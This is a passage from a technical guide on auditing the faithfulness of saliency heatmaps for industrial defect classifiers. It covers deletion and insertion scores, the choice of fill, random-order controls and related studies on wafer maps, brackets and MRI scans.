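| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.525 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.432 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.495 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the order of the networks by confidence drop is stable, and it is the same at all three thresholds. The deletion score gives a different order, with DenseNet121 last instead of second. Its brightest pixels seem to matter more than those of the other two Grad-CAM heatmaps, but its ranking of the remaining pixels is worse. An inspector usually sees only the bright region, so the confidence drop is closer to what the inspector relies on.

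Some researchers combine the two areas by subtracting deletion from insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses this difference as its main measure of faithfulness. Subtracting helps when a network stays confident on almost any image, because the high values this produces on both curves partly cancel. For the bracket, the difference is 0.39. A heatmap with a deletion score of 0.10 and an insertion score of 0.49 would also get 0.39, as would one with 0.45 and 0.84. The first would be much better at finding what the rejection depends on, and the second at finding what is enough to cause it. An audit that reports the difference should therefore also give the deletion and insertion scores.

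The minimal deletion set is the smallest share of pixels that the program must remove, in the heatmap's order, before the predicted class changes. Despite the name, removing pixels in a different order might change the class with fewer removed. If the bracket classifier rejects parts above 0.5, the class changes when about 21% of pixels are removed, estimated by straight-line interpolation. Møller and colleagues measured the minimal deletion set for a ResNet50 network on everyday photographs and found averages of 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients, a gradient method. This score is easy to explain to a production manager because it concerns the accept-or-reject decision. However, it needs a rule for images whose class never changes, which can happen with good parts.

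### Stability, and how a fixed heatmap passes

Stability asks whether the heatmap stays similar when the image changes in ways that should not matter. Jia and colleagues altered each wafer map five times with small rotations, shifts and noise, and averaged the cosine similarity between the original heatmap $h(x)$ and each new one:

$$\text{Stability} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x'_k)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(x'_k)\rVert}$$

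Here $K$ is 5 and $x'_k$ is the image after alteration $k$. The dot multiplies the two heatmaps pixel by pixel and adds up the products, and the double bars are a heatmap's length as a vector. The score is 1 for identical heatmaps and 0 for heatmaps that highlight entirely separate pixels.

An explainer that ignores the image and always returns the same heatmap scores 1. Nearly uniform heatmaps also score high. For example, if a slight alteration changes the values of a four-region heatmap from (5, 5, 5, 6) to (6, 5, 5, 5), the brightest region moves from one end to the other, but the similarity is still 110/111, or about 0.99. The same move from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 0) would score 0.

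On the wafer maps, ResNet18+CBAM's Grad-CAM heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, and their mean stability was 0.834. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps changed visibly with the defect but scored only slightly higher, at 0.845. DenseNet121 had the highest median stability, about 0.99, even though its heatmaps did worst on deletion. Its blank maps scored close to 0, although they carry as little information as a fixed blob.

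The alterations cause part of the problem. If the program shifts a wafer by three pixels, a heatmap that follows the defect shifts too, which lowers the stability score. An auditor can undo the shift before comparing heatmaps, or use only alterations that leave everything in place, such as noise and brightness changes. Subtracting each heatmap's mean before the comparison also helps. In the four-region example, this reduces the similarity from 0.99 to −0.33. The most direct check is to compare heatmaps of different parts. If they are as similar as two heatmaps of the same part, a high stability score is uninformative.

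### Object detectors and anomaly detectors

Everything so far assumes a network that gives one answer for the whole image. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence. If a casting has two scratches and a program removes the pixels that explain the first, the detector still finds the second. A deletion curve that follows the class "scratch" would therefore stay high, so a good heatmap would appear to fail.

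Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, solve this with a score called D-Deletion. After each removal, the program counts only boxes that have the right class and still overlap the original box sufficiently:

$$D_k = \max_j\; o_j \cdot [c_j = c]\cdot[\mathrm{IoU}(b_j, b) > \gamma]$$

In this formula, $o_j$, $c_j$ and $b_j$ are the confidence, class and position of box $j$ after step $k$, while $c$ and $b$ are the class and position of the box under audit. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score is the area under the curve of $D_k$. If the detector loses the first scratch but still detects the second with confidence 0.85, the class-only curve is at 0.85 and the D-Deletion curve is at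 0.

The threshold $\gamma$ can affect the result considerably. If removing half of a long scratch makes the detector draw a box half as long inside the old one, the IoU is 0.5, so the detection counts as lost with a threshold of 0.5 and as intact with 0.4. Andres and colleagues also define a version of the minimal deletion set in which deletion stops when the class changes or the overlap becomes too small. They tested their approach on a detector for two robot work cells, with 96 images of one and only 7 of the other. The definitions are sensible, but that is too little data to show how the scores behave on a production line.

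Deletion and insertion need more adaptation for anomaly detectors, which learn from good parts only and give each image a score that rises as the part looks less like those in the training set. Both are defined for a probability between 0 and 1, but an anomaly score may have no upper limit. An auditor could divide the score by the rejection threshold to put different products on a similar scale. MVTec AD was designed for anomaly detectors, but the experiment by Jia and colleagues used classifiers, so it doesn't show how to audit an anomaly detector.

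The fill used to replace removed pixels is a bigger obstacle, because it is itself an anomaly. If a program blacks out a scratch on a steel plate, the detector may react more strongly to the black patch than to the scratch, which makes the deletion curve rise. Insertion starts from an image that is abnormal everywhere, so its curve may fall as the real part appears. A more meaningful test would replace the marked region with the surface of a good part and record whether the score falls below the threshold. In many anomaly detectors, the image's score is the highest value in the heatmap, so the two always agree, and the auditor has to determine which pixels of the photograph produced that peak.

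### How reliable the scores are

An average over many images can be precise even when the score is erratic on individual ones. Tomsett and colleagues tested for this with a statistic that psychologists use to see whether different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explainers from best to worst, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable.

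The experiment used one convolutional network, 10,000 small photographs, four explainers and an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network. The highest alpha for any score was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The explainer with the best average score may therefore not score best on a given image, so an auditor can't use these averages to choose the best heatmap for a particular part.

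Tomsett and colleagues also removed the least important pixels first. With a good explainer, the model's confidence should stay high for as long as possible, and the explainer should score well in both removal orders. Instead, the rankings were reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. It assigns low importance to large plain areas, which can be removed with little effect. Factory photographs often show a part on a plain background, so this version of the test could easily favour a drawing of the part's outline over a real explanation.

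These results come from a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration of what can go wrong. They removed at most 100 of 1,024 pixels, which covers only the first tenth of a deletion curve. Vandersmissen and Oramas later ran related checks on larger photographs, with two networks and eight explainers. Their results on settings are more reassuring. For one network, different versions of the deletion score had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, compared with 0.57 to 0.77 when Tomsett and colleagues changed only the fill. But they did not repeat the test that had produced the most worrying result, which checked whether individual images agree on the ranking.

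Vandersmissen and Oramas found that the coarseness of a heatmap affects its scores. On ResNet-50, the finely speckled heatmaps of Integrated Gradients scored 0.059 on deletion and 0.50 on insertion. Grad-CAM's smooth blobs were worse on deletion, at 0.169, and better on insertion, at 0.616. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the speckled heatmaps, deletion worsened to 0.134 and insertion improved to 0.55, although the blurring had added no information about the network. Speckled heatmaps probably do better on deletion because a few scattered changes can disrupt a network's answer, and worse on insertion because a few scattered pixels on an empty image don't form anything it can recognise. An auditor who compares Grad-CAM with a finer method should therefore blur both to the same resolution, or at least report both scores.

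Vandersmissen and Oramas go further and argue that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation, because the two scores were negatively correlated for every explainer. This conclusion holds only if they first reversed one scale so that higher was better on both. On the original scales, higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion, so a negative correlation would mean that the scores agree.

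Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the alpha test to a score that doesn't remove any pixels. They arranged four photographs in a mosaic, two of them showing the target class, and measured how much of the heatmap's positive importance fell on those two. On a broad set of everyday photographs, alpha was 0.71 for a ResNet50 network but below 0.6 for a smaller network, VGG11. A more reliable type of score is evidently possible, but its reliability varies with the network. An auditor who has already scored several explainers on the same images should calculate alpha, since doing so requires no further queries.

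Reliability alone is also not enough. Fresz and colleagues point out that a heatmap with a single bright pixel on the right photograph would get a perfect mosaic score even though it would be useless. They add that the score does not reveal when a network relies on a background shared by all images of a class, much as the bracket classifier relied on the clamp.

### Heatmaps trained on the score

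Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so a program can search for the order that scores best. Møller and colleagues published a method for doing this, Ra-NEM, in October 2026. It trains a heatmap network to explain the original network, which stays unchanged. For each training image, the program picks a number *k* at random, keeps the *k* pixels that the heatmap network ranks highest and replaces the rest. It then adjusts the heatmap network to raise the original network's confidence in its original answer. The insertion score is that confidence averaged over all values of *k*. Gradients can't pass through the all-or-nothing choice of the top *k* pixels, so the method uses a smooth approximation during training.

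Averaged over 1,000 photographs and four networks, Ra-NEM scored 0.494 for insertion minus deletion, against 0.422 for RISE. It took about 0.004 seconds per heatmap, while RISE took nearly 13. It was the best method on three networks but fifth on VGG16, where RISE led by 0.139. Møller and colleagues knew of no earlier method that optimised the curves directly, but Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues had published one in April 2026, in *Learn to Rank*, and cite another before it.

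This method is attractive for a line that needs a heatmap for every part within milliseconds. It also improves faithfulness in the narrow sense, because the heatmap does find pixels whose replacement changes the output. However, it uses the deletion score, which was meant to be a test, as its training target. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a method which optimises individual pixels can exploit fine artefacts and end up targeting weaknesses of the network's architecture. On a steel bracket, it might find scattered pixels on bare metal that turn "reject" into "accept" when blackened, even though they may have had nothing to do with the original rejection. To reduce this risk, Schinagl and colleagues rank regions instead of pixels, vary the grid during training and penalise isolated peaks. They still describe the scores as proxies for the quality of an explanation.

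Møller and colleagues offer some evidence beyond the main score, but it is less independent than it looks. Ra-NEM beat RISE on one network with noise, zeros and blur as the fill, but it had used all three in training. Its heatmaps also changed almost completely when the first network's weights were randomised, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. This shows that the heatmaps depend on the network, but such a change would be expected because the second network receives only the first one's internal signals.

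Ra-NEM may also be less reliable on unusual parts, because it predicts the heatmap from what it learned on other images, whereas RISE measures how the network responds to the image in question. Møller and colleagues think this is the main reason Ra-NEM sometimes scores worse, and they show cases in which it highlights the wrong area. Suppose a classifier relies on the scratch for most brackets and on the clamp for a few. A trained explainer could highlight the scratch every time with little effect on its average score. If a supplier uses such an explainer, the auditor should ask which scores, fills and images were used to train it, and then score it with a fill and a patch size that were not. The auditor should look especially closely at the results for false rejects and escaped defects, since a prediction learned from ordinary parts is most likely to be wrong on them.

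## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

A program that computes a deletion score has to replace pixels rather than remove them, because a network's input is a fixed-size grid with a number in every cell, and no number means "nothing here". In a photograph of a steel bracket, for example, a black patch could be a hole, a shadow or a burn mark. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out pixels can therefore bias the methods engineers use to debug a model.

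The fill that replaces removed pixels should erase the evidence they held, so that a drop in the network's confidence reflects the loss of that evidence. It should also keep the image similar to the training images, because confidence may drop on any image that looks strange. These requirements conflict. In a photograph of a scratched bracket, for example, a light blur keeps the bracket realistic but may leave the scratch visible. A patch of solid colour hides the scratch but adds a shape that no training photograph contains.

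In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that classified 76.68% of everyday photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information a network needs. The original network had failed mainly because it had never encountered such images. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, give examples in which deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels changes the prediction even though most of the content is still visible.

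Other fills fail to remove the evidence. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring over segments of a photograph. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the network than using one colour for all of them, and the problem grew as the segments got smaller. A small segment inside a rust stain, for example, stays rust-coloured when filled with its average colour. With a single colour, the network may still get information from the pattern of filled pixels, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes. If a heatmap traces a scratch exactly, filling the traced pixels with one colour redraws the scratch in that colour.

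### How a blur fill reversed the wafer-map ranking

Jia and colleagues scored the same heatmaps on 198 wafer maps twice, once with the removed pixels set to zero and once with them replaced by the corresponding pixels of a blurred copy of the map.

| Network and explainer | Deletion score, zero fill | Deletion score, blur fill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.472 |
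| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.260 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.073 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.137 |

When the removed pixels are replaced with zeros, ViT-Tiny is far ahead and DenseNet121 is last. When they are replaced with blur, ResNet18+CBAM is best, and ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny are almost level at the bottom. A supplier who chose the fill after seeing these results could make either ViT-Tiny or ResNet18+CBAM look most faithful.

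Jia and colleagues attribute the change to what each fill does to a wafer map. Zero encodes the background, so setting a failed die to zero removes the record of its failure. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and in a compact cluster of failures the neighbours have failed too. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps may rank the right pixels first and still score badly, because the blur leaves enough of the cluster for the network to recognise.

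The arithmetic supports this explanation for large defects. The blur was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. It preserves about 91% of the contrast between the centre of a 12-by-12-pixel failed cluster and the surrounding dies, but only about 13% for a line one pixel wide. If the explanation is right, the blur should raise ViT-Tiny's scores much more for Center than for Scratch. The published averages combine all classes, so an auditor would need the per-class scores to check this.

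Neither fill produces realistic wafers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that zeros in the interior create patterns unlike the training data, in effect wafers with holes. The blur creates values between "pass" and "fail", which no real die has, although they had chosen a resizing method that avoids such values.

They ran the random control only with the zero fill, so it is unclear how good a score of 0.693 is under blur. ViT-Tiny's heatmaps would still be clearly informative if a random order scored 0.80, but worse than chance if it scored 0.65. The result therefore shows that the ranking depends on the fill, not that Attention Rollout fails under blur. ResNet18+CBAM's lead is also hard to interpret, because that network may lose confidence faster than the others when any part of a map is blurred.

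### Why the best explainer depends on the fill

The same dependence exists in a model simple enough to work out by hand. A linear model multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If the fill has the value $c$, replacing pixel $i$ lowers the output by:

$$w_i\,(x_i - c)$$

The deletion score is lowest when the program starts with the pixels that cause the largest drops, and the size of each drop depends on the fill value $c$. Suppose pixel A has value 0.9 and weight 1, while pixel B has value 0.5 and weight 2. With a zero fill, the drops are 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so the best heatmap ranks B first. With a mid-grey fill of 0.5, the drops are 0.4 for A and 0 for B, so the best heatmap ranks A first. The mid-grey fill can't remove B because B is already mid-grey, just as a black fill can't remove a black scratch.

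*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) proves that with a zero fill, the best order on a linear model ranks pixels by $w_i x_i$. Integrated Gradients, occlusion sensitivity and RISE (which itself hides pixels with zeros) all produce this order. The paper then considers a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, and concludes that the best explainer is Saliency, which ranks pixels by weight alone. This second proof appears to have a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the output by $0.5\,w_i$ on average, and the score is lowest when the pixels with the smallest weights are replaced first, which is the reverse of Saliency's order. The paper's main conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ with the zero fill and only on $w_i$ with the noise fill.

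They also tested more than 15 explainers on a ResNet50 network with 11 fills, including solid colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking by deletion score varied greatly with the fill. The ranking by insertion score was much steadier because, on average, 80% of that score came from images that were far from the training data, as measured by the network's internal features. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so it favours the explainer that most quickly restores an image the network can recognise. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from fairly realistic images. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a stable insertion ranking as confirmation of an unstable deletion ranking. Subtracting one score from the other didn't solve the problem, since the resulting ranking also changed with the fill.

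For each fill, Picard and colleagues then measured removal by how far the network's raw scores fell, and realism by the distance from the filled image to the nearest training image, again in the network's features. Among the ordinary fills, those that removed more also moved the image further from the training data.

One of their checks, quick enough for every audit, was to give the network images made entirely of fill. For most fills, the network confidently predicted some class. With such a network, the final value of a deletion curve depends on the fill. The MVTec AD experiment by Jia and colleagues shows signs of this. In one test with RISE heatmaps and a zero fill, the vision transformer's mean deletion score was 0.989. A curve with 20 equal steps that stayed at 1 and dropped to 0 only at the last step would score 0.975. The network must therefore have favoured "defective" even when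 zeros had replaced the whole image, and no heatmap could have scored well on it.

### A fill that hides the difference from random order

A fill can also be so disruptive that a good heatmap and a random one score the same. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) audited heatmaps from a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They used 116 test scans and four ways of removing patches. The table shows mean deletion scores for Grad-CAM and for a random order.

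| Method of removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White fill | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM's score hardly changes between the rows. Almost all of the difference comes from the random order, which scores nearly as well as Grad-CAM with black fill but much worse with attention masking. Attention masking leaves a patch's pixels unchanged and makes the network ignore them. With black fill, the 95% intervals for the two orders overlap, so an auditor who used only that fill would have concluded that the heatmap was no better than chance.

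This is probably because the black fill destroys the prediction wherever it lands. An even split among three classes gives each a confidence of about 0.33, and the random order's average under black is close to that. Once a few black patches have reduced the confidence to this level, a better order can gain little advantage.

However, Poolpol and colleagues used an extreme black in this experiment, ten standard deviations below the average intensity and outside the range of their test scans. Using the darkest value in each scan instead restored most of the gap. Factories should therefore keep the fill within the range of real pixel values, which is easy to do. The study also tested a single network, whose accuracy was only 0.57, so the gaps may differ in size for a well-trained inspection system.

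### Retraining the network after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with unfamiliar images by making them familiar. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. The program computes a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. It replaces the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. It trains a new network of the same design on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images.
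4. It repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

A steep fall in accuracy suggests that the heatmaps found informative pixels. Since the new network has learned to ignore the fill, the fill's strangeness should no longer affect accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each of five removal levels to average out chance differences, or 25 networks per explainer.

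ROAR tests a different network from the one in service, which is a bigger problem for an audit than the computation that retraining requires. In the bracket example, if a faithful heatmap marks the clamp, ROAR removes the clamp from every image, and the new network learns to recognise scratches. Its accuracy stays high, so the heatmap appears to have marked something unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone. This may be acceptable in research on which pixels contain information about a class, but an auditor wants to know which pixels a particular network uses, and ROAR can give the wrong answer when that network relies on a shortcut.

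ROAR also gives better scores to blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph without using an explainer. The retrained network was still 71% accurate when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28% accurate when they removed one random rectangle of the same area, because removing scattered pixels leaves most shapes recognisable. They then blurred the heatmaps of several explainers. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. The results for Grad-CAM showed no clear change, probably because its heatmaps are already coarse.

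### Interpolating from the remaining pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. A network trained only on the masks, which show where pixels were missing but none of the image, classified small photographs with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. When the removed pixels are filled with a fixed colour, a retrained network can detect the mask in the picture, so ROAR may raise or lower a heatmap's score because of the mask's shape.

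Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the filled pixels hard to spot. It assumes that each removed pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 direct}} x_n + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x_n$$

If some neighbours are also missing, the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that the fill isn't unnaturally smooth.

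For example, a vertical scratch one pixel wide might have a brightness of 0.2 on steel with a brightness of 0.8. If the program removes a single scratch pixel, ROAD gives it the value (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/6 + (4 × 0.8)/12 = 0.6, so the scratch fades at that point. If the program removes the whole scratch, every missing pixel becomes 0.8 and the scratch disappears. A blur fill would not erase the scratch, because it averages over the original image, including the removed pixels, while ROAD uses only the pixels that remain. However, if the heatmap covers the middle of a large stain but not its rim, ROAD rebuilds part of the stain.

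Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed colour and no retraining, the two rankings were unrelated (correlation 0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.58. The results with and without retraining also became similar, so the researchers dropped the retraining. Evaluating one explainer then took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

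ROAD is practical for an audit because it needs only edited images and works on the network in service. But blurring a heatmap still tends to improve its score. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons. They recommend reporting a measure of blurriness next to the score. ROAD is also a poor fit for wafer maps, where an average of "pass" and "fail" has no meaning.

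### Repainting the region with a generative model

Linear interpolation turns a large gap into a smooth smear, whereas an image generator can fill it with realistic texture. Cohen and colleagues use one to test whether the marked pixels really separate the predicted class from its closest rival:

1. The program notes which class the network ranks second.
2. It divides the heatmap into patches and masks the top 10% to 50%.
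3. It asks Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to repaint the masked area as the second class.
4. It counts a success only if the network now predicts that class.
5. It weights each success by how far the heatmap for the new class falls on the repainted area or on areas that already supported that class.

The fourth step guards against the odd predictions that ordinary fills can produce, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for a partly deleted animal. In their experiments, this method separated real heatmaps from random ones more clearly than deletion, blur or the average colour. It also matched people's preferences better, but that is weak evidence in an audit, because people would also prefer the heatmap that wrongly highlights the scratch on the bracket.

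In inspection, the natural alternative to "defective" is "good", so the generator would have to repaint the marked area as sound metal. A public generator is unlikely to accurately draw a sound casting from a particular factory. Cohen and colleagues had to leave out classes that Stable Diffusion couldn't draw, so a factory would probably have to train its own generator on good parts.

Even a perfect generator can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the program removes the snow, the generator fills the gap to match the rest of the scene, which produces snow again. A generator trained on brackets might likewise repaint the clamp in the corner. The confidence would then stay high, and a faithful heatmap would get a bad score. Picard and colleagues also show two quite different masks that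 lead to nearly the same repainted picture, and hence to similar scores.

### Fills that use the network's internals

In a vision transformer, attention masking can remove a patch without replacing its pixels. It sets the attention weights for that patch to zero in every layer and rescales the others. If the class token draws on patches A, B and C with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking A changes the weights of B and C to 0.6 and 0.4. Nothing from A reaches the output, and there is no added colour or texture that could affect the prediction.

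Jain and colleagues see attention masking as a more natural way to represent missing pixels, and Poolpol and colleagues chose it for their main results. It would be a useful third test of ViT-Tiny's wafer heatmaps, which performed so differently with zeros than with blur. However, the auditor needs access to the network's internals, and the method can remove only whole patches. A network that always had every patch in training may also react to the incomplete set itself. Convolutional networks have no equivalent, so attention masking can't serve as a common fill for comparing ViT-Tiny with ResNet18+CBAM.

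Picard and colleagues propose a fill that can be computed for any network whose weights are available. An optimiser adjusts an image until the signals entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of the training images. The result looks like abstract texture and differs greatly between networks. In their tests, it removed more evidence than the standard fills while staying closer to the training data. That comparison is somewhat circular because they measured both properties using the same signals the optimiser had pushed towards zero.

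This fill also has practical drawbacks. The optimiser may not find the best image, and a retrained network needs a new fill. If two designs each have their own fill, their scores may differ because of the fills. The last layer also adds a constant to each class score, even when its inputs are zero. In a dataset that is 85% None, those constants could well favour None, so the auditor should still check what the network predicts for the fill alone.

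### Choosing two fills in advance

No fill in these studies is good enough to use alone, but an auditor can choose two whose weaknesses differ:

1. Choose a main fill that represents "no defect here" in the product's own terms. For a photograph, this could be the same area of an aligned photograph of a good part. For a wafer map, Jia and colleagues justify zero as the background value, but "pass" may be better for dies inside the wafer, because it removes the failure without making a hole.
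2. Choose a contrasting fill that would go wrong for another reason. A patch from a good bracket looks realistic but may put the clamp back if the photograph comes from the same station. The average colour of all the photographs looks artificial but contains no clamp.
3. Test both fills on spare images, without any heatmap. Record the network's output for an image made entirely of fill. Then place small patches of the fill at random on good parts. If the network starts rejecting them, it treats the fill as a defect. Finally, cover some known defects and check by eye that they have disappeared.
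4. Write both fills into the plan with their exact settings. Zero means black in a raw photograph but the average colour in one that software has normalised to a mean of zero. A blur of 3 pixels is strong on a 64-pixel wafer map, while the equivalent on a 1,024-pixel photograph is 48.
5. Score the heatmap and the random control with both fills on the same test images, and report all four results.

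The illustrative criteria for the bracket claim specified two fills, zero and blur. The third step might rule out zero, because black pixels would barely alter a dark scratch. Blur would suit hairline scratches but not broad dents. The auditor can still change either fill before computing any heatmap scores.

If the heatmap beats random order with only one of the two fills, it fails a criterion that requires both. The auditor can still report that it beat random order with one fill, and name that fill. A further test, such as attention masking, may help explain why the results differ, but the auditor shouldn't change the fail to a pass because of a fill chosen after seeing the scores.

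## Comparing the heatmap with random orderings and model-agnostic methods

In the five-point example, the rejected bracket's heatmap had a deletion score of 0.30. To judge that score, suppose the program also removes the bracket's pixels in several random orders and averages the confidence at each step:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, heatmap order | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
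| Confidence, random order | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The score for the random order is:

$$0.25 \times \Big(\frac{0.96}{2} + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.35 + \frac{0.05}{2}\Big) \approx 0.61$$

The heatmap's score of 0.30 is about half the random order's score, so the heatmap's ranking contains information about the network. If the random order had scored 0.32, a heatmap score of 0.30 would be almost no evidence of this.

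Chance level varies widely between systems. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, a random order scored 0.211 on photographs of hands, while Grad-CAM scored 0.081. On the wafer maps, 0.211 was the best average for any native heatmap.

Some papers rescale the output instead. *Saliency-R1* (2026), a paper on models that reason in words about pictures, sets the output to 0 for a blank image and 1 for the original. For the bracket, this would change the heatmap's score from 0.30 to 0.28 and the random order's from 0.61 to 0.62. Rescaling removes differences in where the curves start and end, but not in how fast the confidence falls in between, so the auditor still needs the random order for comparison.

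### Setting up the random control

Scoring a random order takes as many model calls as computing the heatmap's curve, about 20 per image. Averaging the scores of five random orders takes about 100 calls per image and removes much of the chance variation in a single order's score. The auditor should use the same images, fill and steps as for the heatmap, and can then subtract one score from the other for each image.

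If deletion and insertion use the same fill, the random control can also be used to check the program. Removing a random quarter of the pixels produces the same kind of image as restoring a random three quarters. On average, the random insertion curve is therefore the random deletion curve reversed, and the areas under the two are equal. For the bracket, random insertion would score about 0.61, the same as random deletion. The heatmap's insertion score of 0.69 is only slightly better, even though its deletion score is half that of random deletion.

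Jia and colleagues' random scores for the wafer maps pass this check, since deletion and insertion differ by at most 0.022 for any network. For the hand photographs, the random scores were 0.211 for deletion and 0.605 for insertion. A single fill is unlikely to produce both scores, so the two curves probably used different fills, although the paper describes only a blurred image.

The grain of the random order also matters, because Grad-CAM removes pixels in large blobs while a random order of single pixels removes them as speckle. Whether speckle raises or lowers the score isn't predictable. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the scattered heatmaps of SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, score well because speckle disrupts networks' predictions. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) cites scatter as the reason its own fine-grained heatmaps scored worse on deletion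 than most rivals on medical images. An auditor can add a second random control that fills a coarse grid with random numbers and stretches it to the size of the image, as Grad-CAM does with its grid. Jia and colleagues shuffled only single pixels, so their comparison of Grad-CAM with random order doesn't separate the effect of grain from that of the information in the heatmap.

A heatmap may also beat a random ordering on one score but not the other. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, one version of GMAR, an explainer that combines attention with gradients, scored 0.445 on deletion with attention masking, against 0.512 for random order, and the 95% intervals narrowly missed overlapping. On insertion it scored 0.531 against 0.505, and the intervals overlapped heavily. An auditor who had only the insertion result could not have distinguished the heatmap from a random ordering.

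If no explainer beats random order, the fill may be the cause. Cohen and colleagues measured how far the average explainer was from random order, on a scale set by the best and worst explainers. For a network that tells cats from dogs, the distance was 0.32 when they deleted pixels but only 0.07 when they replaced them with the average colour. That network has two classes, like an accept-or-reject classifier, so a factory could easily have the same problem.

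### Maps that ignore the network

Beating a random ordering is a weak test of a heatmap when the part always sits in the middle of the picture. A fixed blob in the centre would also pass, because removing pixels in its order deletes the part before the conveyor belt. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) warns that an explainer could produce convincing heatmaps of faces by marking the centre, without using the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that the output of an edge detector looks strikingly similar to some explainers' heatmaps.

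An auditor can score such maps the same way as a heatmap, using another 20 calls for each. Three are easy to make for a production line: a centred blob, an edge map of the photograph, and the average of the system's heatmaps for other parts. The average is especially useful. If a bracket's heatmap scores no better than the average heatmap of 200 other brackets, the bracket's heatmap contains no usable information about that bracket.

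For wafer maps, the obvious heatmap that ignores the network ranks all failed dies first. Replacing dies in that order with a zero fill would erase the failure pattern within the first few steps, and the heatmap might well score close to ViT-Tiny's. Jia and colleagues didn't include such a heatmap, so it is unclear how much of ViT-Tiny's good score comes from information about the network and how much from locating failed dies.

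### Randomising the weights

An auditor who has the weights can test directly whether an explainer uses them. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the following procedure:

1. Compute heatmaps for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmaps again.
3. Continue with the layer below, and so on, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original, for example by rank correlation.

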